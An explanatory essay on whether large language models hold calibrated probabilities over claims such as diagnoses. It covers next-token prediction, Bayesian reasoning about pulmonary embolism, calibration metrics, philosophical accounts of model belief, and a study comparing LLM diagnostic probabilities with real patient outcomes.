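# Whether large language models hold probability distributions over their beliefs, and what this means for calibration

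## Next-token prediction, diagnostic probability and calibration

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them medical questions. A medical answer is more useful with a probability, because a doctor wants to know how likely pneumonia is as well as whether it is possible. Researchers disagree about whether a language model holds probabilities for claims about the world, such as "this patient has pneumonia", or only for text. The answer matters for calibration, which is how well probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true.

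### From text to a next-token distribution

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts, usually by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the procedure turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens or more. Most common words end up as a single token, while the name of a rare disease may take several.

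For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_v$ from the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The patient was short of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "breath", 2 for "sleep" and 1 for "money". The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which a real model computes over its whole vocabulary at every position in the text.

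To write, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

After "The most likely diagnosis is", a model might give "pulmonary" a probability of 25%, and after "pulmonary" it might give "embolism" 60% and "edema" 30%. The text "pulmonary embolism" then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. "Pulmonary edema", which is fluid in the lungs and often a sign of heart failure, has 7.5%. The 25% covers every continuation that starts with "pulmonary", so it isn't the probability of any one disease.

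Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In the example above, the loss for that position is about 0.07 if the text continues with "breath" and about 3.1 if it continues with "sleep". To see what keeps the average loss low, suppose that 70 of every 100 training passages continue a phrase in one way and 30 in another. A model that gives the first continuation 90% has an average loss of 0.76, and one that gives it 50% has 0.69. At 70% the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. Baptista and colleagues show more generally that if the family of models is rich enough to include the true conditional probabilities, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces them.

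"True" here means true of text, but the mathematics doesn't require the objective to be about text. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes clinical models with the same kind of objective, with a patient's outcome in place of the next token. A model that does well on that objective approximates the probability of the outcome given the patient's characteristics. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models, by contrast, produce distributions over sequences of tokens and were not built as classifiers over outcomes. The phrase "the model's probability" therefore has several meanings.

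### Base, post-trained and reasoning models

A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

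In post-training, developers first train the base model on example questions with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pre-training. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on it. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. A newer step uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The model produces several answers to each problem, and training makes the tokens of the correct ones more likely.

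Reasoning models are made by doing a lot of this last step. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successes, and Lambert describes how the rest of the industry soon followed. Such a model writes a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before its answer. When it reaches the name of a disease, its next-token distribution depends on whatever reasoning it happened to write first.

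A post-trained model still ends in a softmax that produces a next-token distribution. But the argument about 70 passages in 100 no longer determines what those probabilities should match, because the later training steps optimize for reward instead of matching the frequencies of text. Post-training also changes calibration.

### A breathless patient

A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor considers pneumonia, an infection of the lungs; pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs; and heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Symptoms alone rarely identify the cause. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) lists shortness of breath, chest pain and a rapid heartbeat among the signs that embolism shares with other conditions. Suppose the doctor gives pneumonia a probability of 50%,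 embolism 20% and heart failure 30%. These numbers are invented, and the example makes the simplifying assumption that the patient has exactly one of the three conditions.

These are pre-test probabilities. The doctor now orders a test for embolism with a sensitivity of 90%, which means that 90% of patients with an embolism test positive, and a specificity of 80%, which means that 80% of patients without one test negative. The other 20% of those without an embolism test positive all the same. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of embolism after a positive result:

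$$P(\text{embolism}\mid +)=\frac{0.20\times 0.90}{0.20\times 0.90+0.80\times 0.20}=\frac{0.18}{0.34}\approx 0.53$$

Among a thousand such patients, 200 have an embolism, and 180 of them test positive. Of the 800 without an embolism, 160 also test positive. So 180 of the 340 patients who test positive have an embolism. If false positives are equally common in patients with pneumonia and heart failure, a positive test lowers the probability of pneumonia from 50% to about 29% and of heart failure from 30% to about 18%.

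Doctors often do this calculation in odds, as *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis* does for embolism. Multiplying the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, or 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, so a positive result raises the odds to 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, which is again a probability of 53%. For a negative result, the ratio is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the probability of embolism drops to 3%.

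The probability after a test depends heavily on the probability before it. The *2026 AHA/ACC/ACCP/ACEP/CHEST/SCAI/SHM/SIR/SVM/SVN Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for embolism have one. If the pre-test probability is 10%, the same positive result raises it only to 33%.

Doctors need the probability of a diagnosis because they act on it. Gao and colleagues point out that a 20% probability of pneumonia can mean something very different to a clinician from a 90% probability, though a model might answer only "pneumonia" in both cases. A doctor would usually start antibiotics at 90%, but at 20% would want to look for other causes first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the standard theory, which comes from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and uses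 two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor drops the diagnosis. Between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, it is worth testing. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without further tests.

The embolism guideline gives probability thresholds for some of these steps. Creager allows doctors to stop without any test when the probability is below 15% and the patient also passes a bedside checklist of eight items. Below 50%, a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment of dissolving clots, can make a scan unnecessary. Above 50%, the patient goes straight to imaging. The doctor's estimate of the probability may come from unaided judgement or from a points score such as the Wells score, which counts 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100 and 1 point for cancer, and a language model would be another source.

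The guideline also accepts a miss rate of 2%. The invented patient still has a 3% chance of an embolism after a negative result, so the invented test does not meet that standard for this patient. By Bayes' theorem, a negative result would lower the probability to 2% or less only if the patient's pre-test probability were about 14% or lower. An error of six percentage points in the pre-test probability is therefore enough to change what the doctor should conclude.

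### Coherence, calibration and discrimination

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which can be checked without knowing what the patient turned out to have. The doctor's 50%, 20% and 30% sum to 100%, as they must if exactly one of the diagnoses is right. A forecaster who gave 50%, 40% and 30% would be incoherent. So would one who accepted the pre-test figures and the properties of the test but put embolism at 80% after a positive result, because those figures imply a different probability.

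Checking calibration does require knowing the outcomes. If the doctor gives hundreds of breathless patients the same three probabilities, including 20% for an embolism, and only 5% of them turn out to have one, the 20% was badly calibrated, even though it was coherent with the other two.

If embolism does affect 20% of these patients, a forecaster who gives every one of them 20% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish patients who have a clot from those who don't. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above false ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged at every cut-off. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen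 patient without it, with ties counted as half. If two patients with an embolism score 40% and 15%, and three without one score 30%, 10% and 5%, there are six pairs to compare. The patient with the embolism scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has an AUROC of 0.5, the level of chance, because every pair is a tie.

A model can just as easily discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) study a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to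 nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. After the division, no patient would reach that threshold, even one who almost certainly had cancer. The original model also underestimates risk, though less severely. In 894 women it had a very good AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. For example, a forecaster might always answer "Does this patient have an embolism?" with the base rate of 20%. When asked "Is this patient free of embolism?", the same forecaster looks at the chart and gives 95% for half the patients and 65% for the other half, and these figures match the observed frequencies. The answers to both questions are calibrated, but they sum to 115% for half the patients and 85% for the rest, instead of 100%.

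The discussion above uses "calibration" in its ordinary sense, which requires that 20% of the cases given a 20% probability, taken as a whole, are true. Van Calster and colleagues call this moderate calibration. Strong calibration, in their terms, requires predicted and observed rates to match within every combination of patient characteristics, which would rule out the forecaster who gives everybody the same probability. They consider strong calibration unachievable in practice.

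### Two scores for a set of forecasts

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into groups of similar confidence. For each group $m$, with $n_m$ members, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share that proved right, and then averages the gaps by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

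$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and seven are right. All ten answers fall into one group because they have the same confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing the total of 2.50 by ten gives a score of 0.25, where lower is better. The model would have got the same Brier score by putting 50% on every answer. With 70% on every answer, it would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21.

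An ECE of zero does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. Its ECE is zero if it puts 70% on every answer, but also if it puts 100% on the seven right answers and 0% on the three wrong ones. The second case is far more useful, and its Brier score is 0, compared with 0.21 for the first. ECE also depends on how one groups the answers. If four of five answers at 60% confidence are right and three of five at 80% are right, each group is off by 20 points. If the groups are merged, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

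The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it mixes calibration with discrimination. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* warns that it can favour a miscalibrated model that ranks patients well over a better-calibrated one that ranks them less well. With five sick and five healthy patients, predicting 50% for everyone is calibrated and scores 0.25. Predicting 60% for each sick patient and 10% for each healthy one scores a much better 0.085, despite an ECE of 0.25. However, the Brier score and cross-entropy loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 70%.

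Ten answers are a very small sample. A model that is perfectly calibrated at 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer of ten unrelated questions right about 7% of the time.

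## What "the model's probability" can mean

Suppose a doctor gives the breathless patient's notes to a language model and wants to know how likely an embolism is. The doctor could take at least five numbers from the model, and all five could differ, as they do in this invented case:

| Quantity | How one gets it | Embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability of the words "pulmonary embolism" after "The most likely diagnosis is" | 15% |
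| Answer distribution | Add up the probabilities of all wordings that name an embolism | 24% |
| Stated probability | Ask how likely an embolism is and take the number the model writes | 35% |
| Encoded probability | Train a small classifier to read it from the model's internal activations | 10% |
| Degree of belief that best explains decisions | Observe which treatments the model chooses | 55% |

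The 15% in the earlier example covers only one wording. If the model also gives 6% to the abbreviation "PE" and 3% to "a blood clot in the lungs", embolism has a probability of 24% in the answer distribution. The nine extra points reflect differences in wording rather than anything about the patient. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers usually estimate the answer distribution by sampling many answers and grouping those that mean the same thing.

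Even the 24% may not be a forecast for the patient. The doctor in the earlier example put embolism at 20%, but should still name pneumonia every time when asked for the most likely diagnosis, so that doctor's answer distribution would be 100% pneumonia. A model that names embolism in 24% of its answers might be reproducing how often doctors name it in similar text, or its reasoning might reach different conclusions on different runs.

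The stated 35% doesn't contradict the 24%, because the two measure different things. The model also generates the stated figure as text, picking "35" from a next-token distribution like any other token, so another run might produce "20".

The encoded 10% comes from a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the output. If the model writes 35% while the probe gives 10%, the written number may misreport information that the model has. But the probe might instead have learned its own diagnostic rule from symptoms encoded in the activations, in which case the 10% is the probe's estimate, not the model's.

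The 55% comes from choices about blood thinners in which the prompt states how bad each error is. If missing an embolism is exactly as bad as treating a patient who has none, treatment minimizes expected harm when the probability of embolism is above 50%. If missing one is two thirds as bad as treating unnecessarily, the threshold rises to 60%. A model that treats in the first case but not the second acts as if the probability were between 50% and 60%. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder connects this approach to a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that an agent with coherent enough preferences must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function under some probability distribution. That distribution can be called the agent's beliefs.

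If the model writes 35% but acts as if the probability were 55%, its choices may not depend on the written number, or it may weigh the harms differently than the prompt specifies. A few choices can't distinguish these explanations, because giving more weight to missed clots has the same effect as a higher probability.

Each of the five quantities also has its own calibration. If 35% of the patients for whom the model writes "35%" turn out to have an embolism, that is evidence of good calibration only for the stated probability.

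### Weak and strong senses of "explicit"

The claim that a model has an explicit probability distribution over diagnoses can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that an observer can recover the distribution from the model's behaviour by sampling answers, asking for numbers or watching choices. The strong claim is that the model contains an internal variable that represents the possible diagnoses and gives each a weight, and that the model uses this variable to compute its output.

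A simple program can have a distribution in the weak sense without having one in the strong sense. One example is a program that stores the records of past patients. For each new patient, it finds the hundred most similar ones, picks one of them at random and prints that person's diagnosis. If 50 of the hundred had pneumonia, 30 had heart failure and 20 had an embolism, repeated runs for the same new patient will print these diagnoses about 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. But no step of the program computes these percentages. If a programmer added a step that counted the diagnoses and chose a test according to the counts, the program would also have a distribution in the strong sense.

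*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what the strong kind would look like in a language model. The model would internally tag a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and would use the tag together with other information to determine what to write.

Testing for this takes two steps, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates with grammar. To choose between "is" and "are", a model has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers first train a probe to read this from the activations, which shows that the information is there. They then remove the information, and if the model starts to get verbs wrong, it was relying on that information. For the breathless patient, the second step would mean raising the encoded probability of embolism from 10% to, say, 60%, and checking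 whether the model now recommends a scan instead of a blood test. Until someone does this, the 10% shows only that the information is present.

### Confidence in an answer and risk to a patient

The answer to "How sure are you?" is a different probability from the answer to "How likely is an embolism?" If a model diagnoses pneumonia with 50% confidence, the 50% is the probability that pneumonia is the right diagnosis. The probability of an embolism, which could kill the patient within hours, could still be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

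With a yes-or-no question, one can convert a model's confidence in its answer into a risk estimate. If the model answers "no embolism" with 80% confidence, it puts the patient's risk of embolism at 20%. But well-calibrated answer confidence does not guarantee well-calibrated risk estimates. Suppose a model answers "embolism" for 50 patients and "no embolism" for another 50, each time with 80% confidence. Of the first 50, 30 have an embolism. None of the other 50 do. The model is right about 80 of the 100 patients, so its answer confidence has an expected calibration error of zero. Its risk estimates, however, are 20 percentage points too high in both groups. It gives 80% to the group in which 60% have an embolism, and 20% to the group in which nobody does.

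Scores on exam questions measure confidence in answers. A doctor who has to decide about a scan needs the patient's risk.

### Measuring a model's credence

None of this settles whether any of the five numbers is a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident of something, they mean it literally. The phrase is unlikely to be shorthand for the probability of a token, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film. It is also unlikely to be shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model, because many of the researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning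 makes sense only if there is a fact about the model's confidence for the number to match.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, or degrees of belief. The best argument is that credences would explain what models can do, such as keeping track of a place as they move through it by text commands. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. Probes of a model's activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations carry some information about truth. It isn't clear that this information works like a belief, or that it comes as a claim paired with a degree of confidence.

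Lastly, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. A stated probability depends on chance, since the model could have written another number. I don't think this is a fundamental problem for an estimate based on many runs, and Keeling and Street themselves consider repeated sampling next.

How often a model gives each answer under repeated sampling depends on settings that the user controls. Programs usually divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a model answering in one token gives pneumonia 50%, heart failure 30% and embolism 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at a temperature of 2, about 42%, 32% and 26%. If the model has a credence, it can't depend on a setting that the user chooses. Keeling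 and Street accept that a temperature of 1 is a natural choice, because developers typically train at that value. They still see no established reason why the frequencies of answers should match a credence, and the example of the doctor who always names pneumonia shows why such a reason is needed.

Token probabilities have the problem that they apply to words, while credences apply to claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, do the same for all the ways to disagree, and ignore the rest:

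$$\mathrm{cr}(p)=\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree})+P(\text{disagree})}$$

If 18% of the probability goes to "yes" and its equivalents, 42% to "no" and its equivalents, and 40% to everything else, the credence in an embolism is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.42), or 30%.

Keeling and Street reject this formula because "everything else" includes answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out these hedges on purpose because they think a model's hedges should match its credence, and one can check this only if the definition doesn't already include them. That reply is reasonable, but it is harder to answer the objection that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the probabilities, since "Is it the case that p?" is only one of many wordings. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to the beliefs that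 a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

### Belief as an inner state or a pattern of behaviour

Economists can infer people's credences by offering them bets, or by paying them for forecasts according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it is unclear whether money would matter to one. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in its activations and propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like.

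Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect truth, and found that their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences. The probes had detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

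Coherence requires the probabilities to obey the rules of probability, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to combinations such as "pneumonia but no embolism". Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on lung disease also works for geography. Herrmann and Levinstein include this partly because researchers would have little use for a representation that needed a new method for every topic. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to speak of belief.

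In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but argue that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. In their view, whether a model has such dispositions depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals, and they consider the evidence inconclusive.

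Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the best explanation of what the system does, whether or not the system has an inner representation of that belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, looking for patterns in behaviour as a whole. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call objective interpretationism. In a comment on the pauldfr blog, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. He says beliefs are just as real if they are part of the best theory of behaviour.

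Wilder notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that one can explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. An explanation that attributes beliefs therefore has to treat the system as at least roughly rational, given its information and aims. Wilder considers this approach useful for strong models in simple decision tasks, where the models come close to the conditions that beliefs should satisfy.

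An interpretationist would treat the 55% in the table as the best candidate for a degree of belief, provided it also helps to explain the model's other choices. Herrmann and Levinstein's best candidate would be the encoded 10%, provided the model uses it. If a model's decisions all fit a probability of 55% but no internal variable stands for it, an interpretationist could still credit the model with a belief, while Herrmann and Levinstein would doubt that doing so is useful.

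Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks instead when the word "belief" is appropriate. Many readers took his earlier argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything as a claim about what models are, but he says he meant to urge caution about words. People learned to use "belief" for creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water, as a person can. The need for caution lessens as developers add images, web searches, code and robot bodies. By that standard, a system that only reads the patient's notes is a poorer candidate for beliefs about embolism than one that orders a blood test, reads the result and changes its advice.

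### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model is like a person, who is irrational when holding contradictory beliefs, or like a toaster, which they call arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on its training. A belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better, so they conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs. The text also contradicts itself, and a base model that reproduced the contradictions would be working as intended. Post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, since truth then becomes part of the internal states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues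 acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward answers they believe are true, whether or not they are. Training on problems whose answers a program can check would avoid this difficulty, but few diagnoses can be checked that way.

Hofweber and colleagues apply an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to models that do aim at truth. Suppose a model gives 60% to "the patient has an embolism" and 60% to "the patient has no embolism". Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whereas 50% on each would give 0.50. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. A model that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

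Incoherent answers from a real model are still hard to interpret, because they might be a failure of rationality or might accurately reflect incoherent training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by training models from scratch on text whose coherence the researchers control.

### A calibrated model that contradicts itself

The accounts of belief have different implications for a model that behaves like the incoherent forecaster described earlier. Its answer to "Does this patient have an embolism?" is always the base rate of 20%, while its answer to "Is this patient free of embolism?" depends on the chart. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities for any one patient don't add up to 100%. For a patient in the lower-risk half, the second answer implies a 5% risk of embolism.

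On Hofweber and colleagues' definition, the model's credences for a patient in the lower-risk half are 20% for an embolism and 95% for no embolism. A base model with these credences violates no norm, but a model that developers trained for truthfulness is irrational to have them. Credences of 12.5% and 87.5% would have been closer to the truth whether or not the patient has an embolism.

Keeling and Street's objection about wording fully applies here. The answers to both questions are calibrated, so calibration can't show which question measures the model's credence. The model might still have a credence that neither question measures.

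Herrmann and Levinstein would examine the model's internal representations. If a probe reads 5% under both questions, and altering that value changes the answer to only one of them, then the model has a fairly stable representation that it doesn't use for the other. If the probe reads 20% under one question and 5% under the other, the representation itself is incoherent, and it is unclear what the model believes. Both cases would count against belief for Goldstein and Levinstein, who require stable behaviour.

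Goldstein's interpretationism can avoid the contradiction by treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, as he does in the comment on the pauldfr blog. If the doctor asks the two questions in separate chats, one agent believes 20%, another believes 5%, and neither contradicts itself. But then "the model" has no single belief, and a calibration study over thousands of chats describes thousands of agents. This approach also doesn't help if the doctor asks both questions in the same chat. Wilder leaves open whether a model is a platform that simulates many agents or a single agent beneath them. If it is a single agent, the contradiction would count against it. Shanahan would advise keeping the caveat and reporting that the model gives 20% when asked in this way.

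The doctor still has to choose a number. Under the embolism guideline, a patient at 5% who passes the bedside checklist needs no test, while a patient at 20% does. The 5% is the better guide because the answers to the second question separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients and are calibrated as well. The doctor can work that out from patient outcomes without knowing which number, if either, the model believes.

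## The argument that next-token prediction does not require a distribution over diagnoses

One argument against crediting a language model with probabilities for diagnoses starts from the way developers train it. It has four premises:

1. Training scores a model only on the probabilities it gives to next tokens.
2. How often authors write about a diagnosis differs from how often patients have it.
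3. A model can predict tokens well without weighing possible diagnoses against one another.
4. The training loss never compares a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another.

If these arguments are right, a model can do everything its training requires without having coherent, calibrated probabilities for what is wrong with a patient.

### The case for each premise

The claim about scoring follows from the formula for the loss, which contains only the probabilities of the tokens that came next. If two models match in the probability they give each token in the training text, they have the same loss, even if only one of them works out the chance of each disease along the way.

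The formula is also a sum in which each term depends on a single stretch of text, so it never compares one prompt with another. Suppose that in the training text, "yes" follows "Does a patient like this have an embolism?" 40% of the time and "Is a patient like this free of embolism?" 70% of the time, because different people wrote the answers. A model gets the lowest loss by reproducing both figures, even though they add up to 110%. Hofweber and colleagues trained a model on partly synthetic text whose coherence they controlled, and they report that its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

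*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes similar contradictions in how the small model Llama 3.1 8B explained its estimates of diabetes risk. Sometimes it wrote that white Americans have more diagnosed diabetes than other groups, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and sometimes that Black and Hispanic Americans have more. The researchers always took the model's most probable tokens, so random sampling can't explain the contradiction.

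*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that written frequencies differ from real ones. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for ethnic groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text for training models. White people were the group most often mentioned with 87 of the diseases, and Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders were mentioned least. But for the 15 diseases with usable CDC figures, Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because there are more white Americans to write about and the count also picked up phrases such as "white blood cells".

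Chen and colleagues then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by it. They compared the rankings with real prevalence using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across widely used models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, the median was −0.05 and the highest value was 0.33. Two families of models trained only on the Pile usually matched the counts in the text better than they matched real prevalence. But they weren't simply repeating the counts, because their top-ranked ethnic group usually wasn't the one mentioned most in the text.

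These models are from 2024 or earlier, and Chen and colleagues did not ask them directly how common a disease was. This omission matters because some texts state prevalence outright. A model that has learned the embolism guideline's figure for how many evaluated patients have a clot has learned a fact about patients, regardless of how often people write about embolism. The premise shows that counting mentions is a bad way to learn prevalence, but not that a model trained on text can't learn it.

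One example is enough to show the remaining premise, that good prediction is possible without weighing diagnoses. The program described earlier, which finds similar past patients and prints one of their diagnoses, never computes a probability, but its output has the right frequencies. Likewise, "calf swelling after a long flight" might have appeared so often before "pulmonary embolism" in a language model's training data that the model predicts those words without evaluating pneumonia as an alternative.

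### "Not required" and "not present"

The premises support different parts of the conclusion that training does not require a distribution over diagnoses. Training doesn't require an internal variable with a weight for each disease, because the loss scores only tokens and a model can predict those without weighing diagnoses. The loss also doesn't compare prompts, so training doesn't require a model's answers to different prompts to be coherent with one another. Even a perfect predictor of text need not be calibrated for patients, because frequencies in text differ from real ones.

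A model might still have a distribution over diagnoses even if next-token prediction does not require one. Training can produce abilities that the loss doesn't specify. The loss has no term for grammar, for example, but a model that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural gets more verbs right. Similarly, base models can be well calibrated over the distinct answers to a question although nobody trained them for that. The same objection applies to a more general argument that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, on which language models don't represent the world because developers train them only to predict the next word. To show that models have no distribution over diagnoses, one would need experiments showing that particular trained models predict medical text without weighing diagnoses.

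### An experiment with 660 patients

Gao and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare a model's token probabilities with real diagnoses. They used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers wrote each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a long sentence that began "Hospitalized patient of age", then gave these sentences to two openly available models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat.

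They obtained probabilities in three ways. For the token score, they asked the model whether the patient had the disease, offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", and applied a softmax to the model's scores for the two options. For the stated probability, they asked how likely the disease was and took the percentage the model wrote. For the third method, they trained a classifier on the model's embeddings, which are the activations of its last hidden layer. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the patients' data. They tested both classifiers on patients held out from training.

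The token scores had a mean AUROC of 0.499 and the stated probabilities 0.509, so both were about at chance. The classifier trained on embeddings did much better, and for sepsis it nearly matched the baseline. With Mistral's embeddings it reached about 0.71 for sepsis, although this fell to 0.64 when the researchers added the patient's ethnicity to the text. Expected calibration errors varied widely:

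| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier on patient data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, token score | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, stated probability | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, classifier on embeddings | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3, token score | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, stated probability | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3, classifier on embeddings | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

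The token scores always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient or disease, so it is misleading that they look better calibrated than the baseline for sepsis. A constant prediction of one in three would have a fairly small calibration error for a disease that 43% of patients have and a larger one for a disease that 11% have, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The score probably reflects the form of the question more than anything about the patient.

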